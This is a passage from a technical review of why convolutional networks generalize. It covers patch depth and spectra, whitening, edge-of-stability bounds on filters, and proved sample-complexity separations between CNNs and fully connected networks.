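Another way to compare the two is to ask how easily a plane can separate one point from the rest. This matters for ReLU networks because each filter's threshold is such a plane, with active patches on one side and inactive patches on the other. The half-space depth of a point $x$ is

$$\operatorname{depth}(x) = \inf_{\|u\|=1} \mathbb{P}\big(u^{T}(X - x) \ge 0\big),$$

where $X$ is a random point from the data. In words, draw every possible plane through $x$, and find the smallest share of the data that lies on one side. If 100 points are evenly spaced on a circle, a line can touch any one of them and leave the other 99 on the far side, so each has depth 1/100. The centre of the circle has depth 1/2. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, use this measure, which is also known as Tukey depth, to describe how easily the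 neurons of a fully connected network can isolate training examples.

For CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues plotted the share of points with at least a given depth. The area under this curve is the average depth, which was markedly larger for patches than for full images. By this measure, patches are harder to isolate, which matters for overfitting at large step sizes.

This result does not follow from the variance spectrum. Stretching or squeezing the data along any direction changes the spectrum but not the depths, because planes remain planes with the same points on each side. For Gaussian data in $m$ dimensions with any spectrum, the depth of a typical point is the share of a normal distribution lying more than $\sqrt{m}$ standard deviations above the mean. That is 4% for $m = 3$ and about one in ten million for $m = 27$. If patches are deep, it must be because they are not Gaussian, for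 instance because many patches are almost flat and cluster near the centre in most directions.

Liang and colleagues tried 512 random directions instead of all directions, so the depths they report are only upper bounds on the exact depths. A random direction also picks up mainly the high-variance components, so the approximate depth depends on the spectrum even though the exact depth does not. Their appendix describes the comparison with 4×4 patches rather than 3×3, so the patch size behind the published curve is uncertain. The ordering of patches and images is plausible, but the size of the gap is not well established.

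### What trained filters do with the spectrum

If filters simply followed the variance, a trained first layer would respond mostly to uniform brightness. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, found something different. They measured the sensitivity of a layer's $K$ filters to each principal component of the patches,

$$e_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (w_k^{T} u_i)^2},$$

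and called the resulting list the energy profile. Random filters have a roughly flat profile. After training, the profile peaked at intermediate frequencies and was low for both the smoothest and the finest patterns. It was nearly identical from one random start to another in VGG11, an 11-layer CNN, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 on three datasets. Between VGG11 and ResNet18 the correlations were 0.80 to 0.92.

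Two experiments by Chowers and Weiss count against one explanation of the profile, that intermediate frequencies are the useful ones for recognizing objects because lighting affects the lowest frequencies and noise affects the highest. When they trained VGG11 on random labels, the profile still had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 with the one from true labels. When they froze the first layer at its random starting weights, deep networks performed almost as well as when that layer was trained.

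They derived the profile instead from a linear CNN with one hidden layer and global average pooling. With $\lambda_i$ as the variance along component $i$, step size $\eta$ and $t$ training steps, the result is

$$e_i \;\propto\; \frac{\big|1 - (1 - \eta\lambda_i)^t\big|}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}} .$$

The formula assumes that labels have no real correlation with any single component. In a finite dataset, chance still produces a small covariance, whose size is proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. The best-fitting weight is this covariance divided by the variance, so its size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, and low-variance directions end up with the largest weights. The numerator is the fraction of the final weight reached so far in training, and it grows slowly where the variance is low. Together, these two effects make the weights peak at intermediate variances during training.

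For small steps, the peak is at a variance of about $1.26/(\eta t)$ and moves toward finer patterns as training continues. In the toy patch at $\eta t = 5$, the formula gives the filters a relative sensitivity of 1.42 to each gradient, 1.24 to each bar and less than 0.5 to everything else, including 0.35 to the constant, which has 91% of the variance.

The formula's correlation with the profiles of real, nonlinear networks ranged from 0.90 on ImageNet to 0.96 on CelebA, a dataset of faces. Chowers and Weiss chose $t$ to fit each profile, and their derivation treats the patches of an image as uncorrelated, although neighbouring patches are correlated. To test the explanation, they also sorted CIFAR-10 images into classes by their energy in the 15th component. The profiles from these labels were no longer similar to those from random labels. The spectrum thus sets the first layer's profile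 only as long as the labels don't favour a particular component.

Kernels in deeper layers look smoother than those in the first. Frija-Altarac and Toews wrote the 3×3 kernels of two ImageNet networks as weighted sums of nine fixed cosine patterns, which resemble the components of the toy patch. The constant pattern and the two gradients accounted for 79% of the squared weights in VGG16 and 62% in ResNet-50, compared with the 33% expected of random kernels. This is consistent with the first-layer result because the averages mainly describe kernels that act on learned features rather than pixels. Only the first of VGG16's 13 convolutional layers acts on pixels, and ResNet-50's first layer is excluded because its filters are 7×7.

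Frija-Altarac and Toews then deleted the other six patterns from every 3×3 kernel. Accuracy fell sharply, but after eight more passes of training with the remaining three patterns, both networks recovered to over 92% of their original accuracy. These networks can therefore keep most of their accuracy with three numbers per kernel instead of nine. Because the retraining began from fully trained weights, it does not show how well such restricted networks would learn from scratch.

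### High variance is not the same as usefulness

The directions that vary most may contain little information about what an image shows. Chowers and Weiss found correlations close to zero between class labels and every individual patch component, in CIFAR-10 and in ten classes of ImageNet. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) trained a small ResNet on whole TinyImageNet images after removing some of the principal components. The network reached 45% test accuracy with only the top components, which held 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with only the bottom components, which held 20%.

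The experiment shows that discarding the low-variance directions loses useful information, even though they contribute little to the pixel values. It does not show that a single low-variance direction is more useful than a high-variance one, because the bottom set is much larger. A few top components account for 90% of the variance, and the bottom set contains most of the other directions. The advantage of the bottom components disappeared for datasets of objects without backgrounds.

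The results above indicate that the concentration of patches determines which directions a filter learns first, but whether that order helps depends on the task. This concentration would directly explain why CNNs learn well from images if the easy directions were also the useful ones, but the results do not establish that.

### Normalization and whitening

The spectrum also depends on how the pixels are preprocessed. Rescaling the colour channels, as in the CIFAR-10 measurement, does not change the correlations within each channel. Subtracting each patch's average brightness has a much larger effect. In the toy patch, it removes 91% of the variance, and capturing 90% of what remains takes four directions, whereas one was enough before the subtraction.

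Whitening multiplies each centred patch by $(\Sigma + \epsilon I)^{-1/2}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The variance along component $i$ becomes $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \epsilon)$, which is close to 1 wherever $\lambda_i$ is much larger than $\epsilon$. If that holds for all 27 components of a colour patch, capturing 90% of the variance takes 25 directions. The variance is then no longer concentrated in a few directions, although the patches contain the same information.

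Classifiers built on whitened patches nevertheless work well. In *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) normalized the brightness and contrast of 6×6 patches, whitened them, and clustered them without labels. They then described each image by how close its patches were to the cluster centres, summed over each quarter of the image, and trained only a linear classifier on these descriptions. With 4,000 clusters, the classifier reached 79.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, better than all previously published results. Whitening was crucial for clustering, but its effect on sparse autoencoders and restricted Boltzmann machines was ambiguous.

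Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, left out even the clustering. They drew patches at random from the training images, whitened them, and recorded which drawn patches were nearest to each patch of an image. After local averaging, a linear classifier reached 86.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 60,000 drawn patches and 36.0% on ImageNet with 2,048. Replacing the drawn patches with random noise lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.1 percentage points, whereas learning 2,048 patches by gradient descent instead of drawing them made almost no difference.

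These classifiers have both locality and weight sharing, since they compare every small patch with the same set of examples. Their success shows that local patches remain informative when no direction dominates the variance. The results don't separate the effects of locality and weight sharing, because neither set of experiments included a version with a different set of examples at each position.

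Whitening can also hurt generalization. In *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) studied networks whose first layer is fully connected and starts from random weights with no preferred direction. Such a network can use its inputs only through the products $x_i^T x_j$ between pairs of examples. If there are no more examples than input dimensions, whitening the training and test images together makes these products zero for all $i \ne j$, so every image is equally unlike every other and the network cannot generalize at all. The damage shrinks as the number of examples grows beyond the number of dimensions, and Wadia and colleagues expect it to be minimal when examples far outnumber dimensions.

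That condition is easier to meet for patches. CIFAR-10 has about 16 images per input dimension, but 45 million patches of only 27 dimensions each. The theorem does not cover shared filters, and overlapping patches are far from independent, so this comparison only roughly explains why whitening patches is safer than whitening images.

### Structure that the spectrum misses

If patches lie near a curved surface, they can vary in all 27 directions overall but in only a few around any given patch. Whitening equalizes the variances but cannot flatten the surface. Thiry and colleagues estimated the number of local directions, called the intrinsic dimension, from the distances between each patch and its nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows like $r^d$, so distances that rise slowly from one neighbour to the next indicate a high dimension. Even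 after whitening, the estimate was only about 10% of the number of values in a patch, or roughly 11 of 108 for a 6×6 colour patch.

*The Local Low-Dimensionality of Natural Images* (Hénaff, Ballé and colleagues, 2014) shows where some of this structure comes from by comparing the responses of two filters to edges of different orientations. Plotted against each other over a whole photograph, the two responses formed a roughly round cloud. Within a small neighbourhood they often lay close to a line, and the line's direction changed from place to place with the edges and textures of the photograph. In noise with the same power spectrum, the local correlations were typically weaker, so the spectrum alone does not produce the effect.

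Principal component analysis of all patches averages over these local lines, which can make the data look higher-dimensional than any single neighbourhood is. Separate filters for each position would not avoid this averaging, because the lines depend on each photograph's content, and the same position contains different edges in different images.

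## Patch geometry and generalization at the edge of stability

A filter that only one training patch activates can memorize one image's label without changing the network's output for any other image. Half-space depth describes how easily a filter can separate a patch from the rest of the data in this way. The step size also affects whether gradient descent can settle on such filters, because it limits how sharply the training loss can curve around a solution.

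### Why large steps rule out sharp solutions

Close to a minimum, the loss is approximately quadratic. Along a single direction with curvature $a$, the loss at distance $e$ from the minimum is $\tfrac12 a e^2$ and its slope is $ae$, so a gradient step of size $\eta$ gives

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - \eta a\, e_t = (1 - \eta a)\, e_t .$$

If $a$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the factor $1-\eta a$ is below $-1$, so every step jumps over the minimum and lands further away on the other side. With many weights, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with curvatures of 20 and 1. At a step size of 0.09, the limit $2/\eta$ is 22.2, and the distance from the minimum along the steeper direction shrinks by 20%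 per step. At 0.11, the limit is 18.2, and the distance grows by 20% per step. Gradient descent can therefore stay at a minimum only if the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, known as the sharpness, is no greater than $2/\eta$.

Cohen and colleagues found that training usually reaches this limit. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the images in every step. With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness rose steadily until it reached the limit of 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. Training did not diverge, however. The loss kept falling unevenly while the sharpness hovered around 200, a regime they named the edge of stability. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 during such a run, the sharpness immediately started rising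 again and stopped at the new limit of 300.

The sharpness often exceeds $2/\eta$ during training, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that it ends slightly below this value. With the cross-entropy loss, however, which most classifiers use, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training. With small random batches, it doesn't settle at any particular value, although larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. Momentum raises the $2/\eta$ limit, to $3.8/\eta$ for a common setting.

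Cohen and colleagues did not claim that sharpness affects generalization. Connecting the two requires working out what a network with limited sharpness can compute. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the definition that later proofs use. A training run is below the edge of stability if, from some step onward, the sharpness stays at or below $2/\eta$, whether or not the run converges.

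### From a curvature limit to a limit on filters

Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied this condition to CNNs in a paper first titled *The Inductive Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks* and later *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* They use the two-layer network with global average pooling whose gradient appeared earlier, with filters $w_k$, thresholds $b_k$, output weights $v_k$ and an output bias $\beta$. The training set has $n$ images with $J$ patches each. Their argument has four steps.

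1. Under squared error, the Hessian is the sum of two matrices. One averages the products $\nabla f\, \nabla f^T$ over the training images, where $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. The other depends on the residuals. It can lower the sharpness by at most $2(R+1)\sqrt{2\mathcal{L}}$, where $R$ bounds the length of the inputs and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss.
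2. The largest eigenvalue of the averaged matrix is at least the squared length of the average gradient.
3. The output bias contributes exactly 1 to that squared length. Each filter contributes one term proportional to $v_k^2$ and one proportional to $\|w_k\|^2$. Because $a^2 + b^2 \ge 2ab$, the two together are at least $2\,|v_k|\,\|w_k\|\,g_k$, where $g_k$ depends on the patches that activate the filter.
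4. Below the edge of stability, the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$. Rearranging gives

$$\sum_{k} |v_k|\,\|w_k\|\; g_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{\eta} - \frac12 + (R+1)\sqrt{2\mathcal{L}} .$$

The product $|v_k|\,\|w_k\|$ measures how strongly a neuron can affect the output. Without $g_k$, the left side would be the path norm, a standard measure of the complexity of ReLU networks. The weight on each neuron is

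$$g_k = P_k^2 \; S_k\, \sqrt{1 + \|c_k\|^2},$$

where $P_k$ is the share of all $nJ$ training patches that activate the filter, $S_k$ is the average amount by which those patches exceed the threshold once the filter has length 1, and $c_k$ is their average.

For a network that fits its training data perfectly, the right side is 4.5 at a step size of 0.2 and 2 at a step size of 0.4. Larger steps therefore restrict large neurons more, but the restriction varies greatly between filters because $P_k$ is squared. If $S_k$ and $c_k$ are similar, a filter that half the patches activate counts 250,000 times as much toward the bound as an equally large filter that one patch in a thousand activates. The full definition takes the smaller of $g_k$ and the value for the same filter with all signs reversed, so filters that nearly every patch activates also count little toward the bound. Those filters act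 almost linearly on the data and add little capacity to memorize.

Stability thus constrains filters whose threshold divides the bulk of the patches, but has little effect on filters that separate only a few patches from the rest. How well it protects against overfitting depends on whether the data allow such a separation.

### Fully connected networks

In an FCN, whole images take the place of patches, and $P_k$ is the share of images that activate a neuron. Qiao and colleagues proved their result for single-number inputs. These lie on a line, where one threshold can separate only the points at either end from the rest, so few points are easy to memorize.

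With more dimensions, the outcome depends on the shape of the data. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues studied FCNs trained on data spread over a mixture of low-dimensional balls, and derived bounds on the generalization gap that depend on the dimension of the balls rather than that of the surrounding space. But they found that gradient descent favours memorization when the data lie on the surface of a sphere. A plane can slice a small cap off a sphere around any chosen point, so an FCN can give every training example its own neuron. Each of these neurons has $P_k = 1/n$, and its weight in the sum shrinks like $1/n^2$, so the stability condition gives no guarantee. This matters for images because standard normalization often places them close to a sphere.

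*The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Wu and Su, 2023) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, proving that stable minima of two-layer ReLU networks generalize regardless of the number of neurons. But the neurons in its model have no thresholds. On data spread evenly around the origin, about half the examples activate each such neuron, so none can isolate a single point.

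### Small patches of points on a sphere

Liang and colleagues' positive theorem concerns the same sphere on which FCNs fail. The inputs are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, every patch contains $m$ of the $d$ coordinates, and both the labels and the network's outputs are bounded. For any network below the edge of stability, the generalization gap is then, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, at most a constant times $n^{-\alpha}$, with

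$$\alpha = \frac{(d-m)(d+3)}{2\big[(d-m)(d+3) + 2d^2\big]} .$$

For 3×3 colour patches in a 32×32 image, $m = 27$ and $d = 3072$, so

$$\alpha = \frac{3045 \cdot 3075}{2\,(3045 \cdot 3075 + 2 \cdot 3072^2)} \approx 0.166 .$$

Halving the bound takes about $2^{1/0.166} \approx 65$ times as much data.

Patches matter because each contains only a small part of a point on the sphere. The squares of all 3,072 coordinates add up to 1, so a patch of 27 coordinates has an average squared length of 0.009 and a typical length of about 0.09. The patches therefore cluster near the centre of a 27-dimensional ball, where a plane can rarely separate one patch from the others.

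The proof makes this precise by choosing a small number $\varepsilon$ and dividing the inputs into two groups:

- Some inputs contain a patch longer than $1-\varepsilon$. The network might memorize these, but their probability shrinks like $\varepsilon^{(d-m)/2}$.
- For all other inputs, every filter that matters has a weight $g_k$ of at least the order of $\varepsilon^d$. The stability condition then limits the ordinary path norm to the order of $\varepsilon^{-d}$, which gives a gap of about $\varepsilon^{-d}/\sqrt n$ when $d$ is large.

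If $m$ is much smaller than $d$, the two contributions are equal when $\varepsilon^{d} = n^{-1/3}$, and both are then $n^{-1/6}$, which gives the exponent of roughly one sixth. In an FCN, $m = d$, so every input belongs to the group the network might memorize, and the probability of that group does not shrink.

The exponent changes slowly with the size of the patch:

| Patch in a 32×32 colour image | Values in the patch | Exponent $\alpha$ | Data needed to halve the bound |
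|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 27 | 0.166 | 65 times as much |
| 7×7 | 147 | 0.161 | 73 times |
| 16×16 | 768 | 0.136 | 161 times |
| Half the image | 1,536 | 0.100 | about 1,000 times |

These numbers give only the rate at which the bound falls. Its size also depends on constants omitted from the theorem's statement, which vary with $d$. One of them contains the factor $2^{(d-m)/2}$, about $10^{458}$ for 3×3 patches. The proof also requires $n$ to exceed roughly $d^4 m$, which is more than $10^{15}$ images here. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, the theorem therefore gives no usable estimate of the error. Liang and colleagues also describe a "blessing of dimensionality", because $\alpha$ rises toward one sixth as $d$ grows with $m$ fixed. But the bound also contains the number of patches $J$, raised to a power that approaches 2/3, and $J$ usually grows with $d$.

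### Stable networks that memorize

A CNN can still memorize at large step sizes if its patches are easy to isolate. In Liang and colleagues' negative theorem, no patch is longer than 1, and every example has a patch $p$ of length 1 that differs from every other patch in the dataset. The network gives each example one filter, with weights equal to $p$. The dot product of $p$ with itself is 1, and its dot product with any other patch is smaller. A threshold $b$ between the largest of those smaller products and 1 therefore leaves the filter active only on $p$. An output weight of $Jy/(1-b)$ then reproduces the label $y$ exactly.

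At most $n$ such filters fit the whole dataset, including any noise in the labels. After a rescaling that leaves the function unchanged, the sharpness is at most

$$1 + \frac{D^2 + 2/J^2}{n},$$

where $D$ is the largest absolute value of a label. With 512 examples of eight patches each and labels no larger than 10, that is about 1.2, far below the limit of 10 at a step size of 0.2. If the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the generalization gap of such a network is at least $\sigma^2$.

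Gradient descent also found such solutions in practice. Liang and colleagues built each input from eight patches of ten numbers, drew each patch independently from its own unit sphere, and trained a CNN on 512 examples with noisy labels. At a step size of 0.2, the network fitted the noise while its sharpness stayed near 10. Many of its filters were active on very few patches. The network had both locality and weight sharing, so together they don't prevent stable overfitting.

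Patches of photographs have greater average half-space depth than whole photographs, which suggests that they are harder to isolate. But the average is not conclusive, because a network can memorize an image by isolating just one of its patches, and a CIFAR-10 image has 900. Measuring the depth of the shallowest patch in each image would be a better test.

### How fast the generalization gap shrinks in experiments

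To test the positive theorem, Liang and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on points from a sphere. A fixed teacher network with 20 hidden units generated the labels, to which they added random noise. The CNN divided each input into blocks of ten coordinates. They varied the number of training examples, $n$, from 128 to 1,024 and trained for 30,000 full-batch steps of size 0.2. If the gap is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, plotting its logarithm against $\log n$ gives a line with slope $-\alpha$.

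| Network | Input dimension | Fitted slope | Slope that the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 10 | −0.03 | none |
| CNN | 100 | −0.34 | −0.158 |
| CNN | 200 | −0.69 | −0.163 |
| CNN | 400 | −0.86 | −0.165 |

The FCN's gap hardly shrank, as the theory allows. The network fitted the noisy labels even though its sharpness settled at the stability limit. The two networks' inputs have different dimensions, so the table does not compare the architectures on the same task. Liang and colleagues chose ten dimensions for the FCN because they expected it to do well there, so the mismatch probably favours it. The FCN's neurons and the CNN's filters each have ten weights, but the FCN's inputs always lie on the surface of a sphere, while the CNN's blocks lie mostly deep inside one.

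The CNN's slopes are steeper than the theorem requires, which is consistent with the theorem because it gives only an upper bound. But the slopes also change far more with dimension than the theoretical exponents do, so something else must be contributing. The task itself may become easier to learn as $d$ grows, because each block of a unit-length input gets shorter and the teacher averages over more blocks, so the teacher's output probably varies less from one input to the next.

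The CNN still fit some of the noise. At $d = 100$, its generalization gap was 1.28 and its excess risk, the mean squared difference between its predictions and the teacher's noise-free outputs, was 0.61, so its training error was $1.28 - 0.61 = 0.67$ below the noise variance. At $d = 400$, the gap was 0.30 and the excess risk was 0.15, so the training error was only 0.15 below the noise variance.

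Liang and colleagues then replaced the artificial inputs with 1,024 CIFAR-10 images. The CNN used 3×3 filters, and both networks again had 1,024 hidden units and a step size of 0.2. After 5,000 steps, the FCN's training error was far below the noise variance of 1, and the network had failed to learn the teacher's function. The CNN's training error levelled off near the noise variance, while its excess risk on 10,000 test images fell.

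The comparison used real photographs, but the task was to match a teacher network, not to recognize what the photographs show. The teacher was a CNN with 3×3 filters and pooling, so the student CNN could represent the correct function with a few filters. The step size may also not be the main reason for the result, because averaging over 900 overlapping patches makes it harder to fit noise at any step size. All the runs described here used a step size of 0.2. Training the same CNN with much smaller steps would help separate the two effects.

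### Whether weight sharing is necessary

The paper's first version, from March 2026, was subtitled *Locality and Weight Sharing Reshape Implicit Regularization*, and according to its abstract, weight sharing was what tied the filters to the distribution of patches. The later version treats weight sharing as inessential and proves an analogous theorem, with the same exponent $\alpha$, for an LCN with separate filters, thresholds and output weights at each position.

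The only change to the proof is that each filter's weight is now based on the $n$ patches at its own position instead of the $nJ$ patches from all positions. On the sphere, patches have the same distribution at every position, so the lower bound on $g_k$ is of the same order. In this theory, locality alone accounts for the exponent.

Weight sharing still affects memorization in two opposing ways. It makes isolating a patch harder, because a shared filter has to exclude $nJ - 1$ other patches, whereas an LCN filter has to exclude only $n - 1$. But if a shared filter does isolate a patch, its term in the stability condition is $J$ times smaller than the LCN filter's. This is because pooling divides the shared filter's output by $J$, so the filter must be $J$ times larger to reproduce the same label, while $P_k^2$ is $J^2$ times smaller.

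An experiment in the first version appears to contradict the later view. Every input contained one informative patch at a random position, close to one of two fixed patterns, and noise everywhere else. An FCN, an LCN and a CNN all fitted the training data, but only the CNN generalized. Liang and colleagues took this as evidence that locality alone is insufficient. A simpler explanation is that the LCN has to learn to detect the patterns separately at every position, and each position contains the informative patch in only one out of $J$ examples. The theorem for LCNs covers uniform data on a sphere, not this task. It also gives only upper bounds, and two networks with equal bounds can have very different generalization gaps.

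Neither proof covers networks with shared filters followed by separate output weights for each position, as in CNNs that end in a fully connected layer. In these networks, the contributions of different positions to a filter's gradient can have opposite signs and cancel, which breaks the third step of the argument.

### Deeper networks, small batches and vision transformers

The theorems apply to two-layer networks, squared error and full-batch gradient descent. Normalized photographs may lie near a sphere but are not spread uniformly over it, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. *Flatland* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether, or how early, gradient descent with a given step size will reach the edge of stability. Small batches might strengthen the effect, since Wu and Su found that the stable minima of SGD generalize better than those of full-batch descent with the same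 step size.

Even where the condition holds, it only excludes solutions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it is less informative about which of the remaining solutions gradient descent tends to reach. The broader link between flatness and generalization is also unsettled. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) cites a large comparison in which sharpness-based measures had the strongest correlation with generalization. It also cites work showing that good minima can be arbitrarily sharp and a 2026 result that SGD does not tend toward flat minima.

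Liang and colleagues nevertheless use their theory to interpret modern architectures. In ConvNeXt, a deep CNN, enlarging the filters from 3×3 to 7×7 improved accuracy on ImageNet, while 9×9 and 11×11 filters added little. They suggest that larger filters supply more context but weaken the regularizing effect of small patches, and that these effects roughly balance at 7×7. They also point out that DeiT-B, a vision transformer, was more accurate with smaller patches.

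This extension is conjecture because none of the theorems covers attention or networks of that depth, and the cited experiments did not measure sharpness or how many patches activate each filter. The explanation also doesn't predict where the trade-off balances, so it can fit almost any result, including ConvNeXt's improvement with larger local regions and DeiT-B's with smaller ones.

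## How many examples each architecture needs: proved separations

Upper bounds on the generalization gap, such as those for stable networks, cannot show that one architecture needs more data than another. For example, *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2022) gives an upper bound on the number of examples that certain convolutional networks need, based on the size of their weights and the layout of their patches. An FCN might learn the same tasks from equally few examples. Ruling that out requires a lower bound, which is a proof that FCNs fail with fewer than a certain number of examples.

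A proof that FCNs need more examples than CNNs must use some property of the algorithms that people actually train FCNs with. An FCN can represent any CNN, so an unrestricted training algorithm could turn it into one, and it would then need no more examples. Li and colleagues used a symmetry in training, which is that gradient descent on an FCN works equally well whichever axes describe the data.

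Theorists usually state such results up to constant factors. The notation $\Omega(d^2)$ means at least some constant times $d^2$ examples when $d$ is large, and $O(d)$ means at most some constant times $d$. A tilde, as in $\tilde O(d)$, means the bound also leaves out logarithmic factors.

### The rotation argument

The first layer of an FCN multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. A rotation $U$ of the input space mixes all the pixel values with one another rather than turning the picture, so a rotated photograph generally looks like noise.

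1. Replace every input $x$ by $Ux$ and the starting weights $W$ by $WU^T$. Because $WU^T Ux = Wx$, the later layers receive exactly the same numbers as before.
2. The first layer's gradient is an error signal times the input, $\delta x^T$. With rotated inputs it becomes $\delta x^T U^T$. After one step, the two weight matrices therefore still differ only by the factor $U^T$, and the same holds after every later step.
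3. If the starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance, $WU^T$ is as likely a starting point as $W$. Training on rotated data therefore gives the same accuracy on rotated test data, on average over the random start.
4. A training set that is large enough for one task is then large enough for every rotated version of it. The FCN has to be able to learn all of them.

The argument breaks down for a CNN because $WU^T$ generally has neither the zeros nor the repeated entries of a convolution.

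A small example shows how the symmetry increases the number of examples an FCN needs. Each image has $d$ pixels, all zero except one, which is $1$ or $-1$, and the label is the sign of that pixel. As in Wadia and colleagues' work on whitening, the FCN can use a new image only through its dot products with the training images. If the nonzero pixel was always zero in training, all these products are zero whatever its sign, and the network can only guess. With fewer than $d/2$ examples, at least half the pixels are new, so the network is wrong at least a quarter of the time. A network with a single weight shared by all pixels could learn the task from one example, and as on the six-pixel ring, this advantage comes from weight sharing, not locality.

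Li and colleagues' main task has inputs of $2d$ independent Gaussian numbers, split into a first half $u$ and a second half $v$. The label depends on which half has the larger sum of squares:

$$y = \operatorname{sign}\big(\|u\|^2 - \|v\|^2\big).$$

Rotation leaves the Gaussian input distribution unchanged, so only the labels carry information about which rotated version of the task the network has to learn, and $n$ binary labels carry at most $n$ bits. The rotated versions include at least $(C/\varepsilon)^{d(d-1)/2}$ rules that pairwise disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs, where $C$ is a constant and the exponent is the number of free angles in a $d$-dimensional rotation. Telling these rules apart takes on the order of $d^2$ bits, so the FCN needs $\Omega(d^2)$ examples, however deep or wide it is. A two-layer CNN that pools over each half needs $O(1)$ examples, a number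 that depends on the desired error but not on $d$. Training only its output layer by gradient descent achieves this bound.

In 2004, Andrew Ng used rotations to show that certain learners need more data than others, but his technique finds a hard task only after fixing the training algorithm. The same task might be easy with another step-size schedule. Li and colleagues' task is hard for every training method that has the symmetry. They also tried a similar label on CIFAR-10 photographs, based on whether the first colour channel has a larger sum of squares than the second. CNNs consistently outperformed FCNs on this task too, although the theorem covers only Gaussian inputs.

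A regression version of the task gives explicit numbers. The network has to predict $\sum_i \alpha_i x_i^2$ from $d$ Gaussian inputs, where the coefficients $\alpha_i$ may differ from pixel to pixel. The rotated versions of these functions include every quadratic form, and a quadratic form has $d(d+1)/2$ coefficients. Suppose the squared error has to fall to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of what a constant prediction of zero would give. For the hardest coefficients, any method with the rotation symmetry then needs at least

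$$\frac{d(d+3)}{2}\,(1-\varepsilon) - 1$$

examples, while a suitable CNN needs at most $d$. With $d = 3072$ and $\varepsilon = 1/2$, that is about 2.4 million examples against 3,072. Weight sharing can't account for this gap, because the CNN needs a separate output weight for every pixel. Its advantage is that it never has to consider products of different pixels, which is a benefit of locality.

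### Optimizers and initializations that escape

The second and third steps of the argument hold only for some training methods. The widely used optimizers Adam and AdaGrad adjust the step size separately for each weight, so their results depend on the choice of coordinate axes. They still treat all pixels alike, so an FCN trained with them learns equally well if we shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way.

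| Part of the training method | Unaffected by rotations | Unaffected only by shuffling pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | SGD, with or without momentum | Adam, AdaGrad |
| Starting weights of the first layer | independent Gaussian | independent, from another common distribution |
| Penalty on the weights | sum of squares | sum of absolute values |

Shuffling gives a smaller lower bound than rotation because it is a much smaller family of changes. In Li and colleagues' example, each image is a ring of $d$ pixels with two bright ones, either adjacent or separated by one dark pixel, and the network has to tell these two textures apart. Suppose a test image has bright pixels at positions 5 and 6, and pixels 6 and 7 were dark in every training image. Swapping pixels 6 and 7 changes none of the training images but turns the test image into one with the other label, so the FCN has no basis for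 treating the two images differently. It needs at least $d/10$ examples to bring its average error down to a quarter, which is 100 examples for a ring of 1,000 pixels. After nine examples, a CNN that fits its training data makes no errors with 99% probability, because it needs only one example of each texture, anywhere on the ring.

### Patterns of consecutive bits

Most of these results compare CNNs directly with FCNs, so they show only the combined effect of locality and weight sharing. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, chose a task in which weight sharing cannot help. Each input consists of $n$ values of $\pm1$, and the label depends on $k$ consecutive values, whose position is unknown but the same in every example.

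The CNN has one layer of filters of width $k$ and separate output weights for every position. With somewhat more than $2^k$ random filters, every pattern of $k$ bits activates some of them, so the output layer only needs to select the right patterns at the right position. If $k$ is about $\log_2 n$, then $2^k$ is about $n$, and gradient descent succeeds with network size and training time polynomial in $n$. The proof doesn't use the fact that different positions share filters, so it also holds for an LCN.

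FCNs struggle when the label is the product of the $k$ bits. Their initial weights don't favour any ordering of the inputs, so a product of neighbouring bits is as hard to learn as a product of any $k$ bits. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ such products, all uncorrelated, and a hidden unit can correlate noticeably with only a few of them. For $n = 1024$ and $k = 10$, the expected squared gradient of an output weight is at most about $3\times10^{-24}$ at the start of training, if the hidden units' outputs stay between $-1$ and $1$. Unless the network is enormous, the gradient is so small that it gives gradient descent almost no information about the label. This separation concerns computation and does not give a minimum number of examples for the FCN.

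In experiments, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz arranged handwritten digits in rows and labelled each row by the parity of its three middle digits. With filters three digits wide, CNNs and LCNs did well at every row length, while FCNs fell to chance at 19 digits. LCNs clearly outperformed CNNs, which is consistent with the informative digits always being in the same position. When the label depended on the first, middle and last digits instead, FCNs did much better than CNNs and LCNs on short rows, and all three did poorly on long ones.

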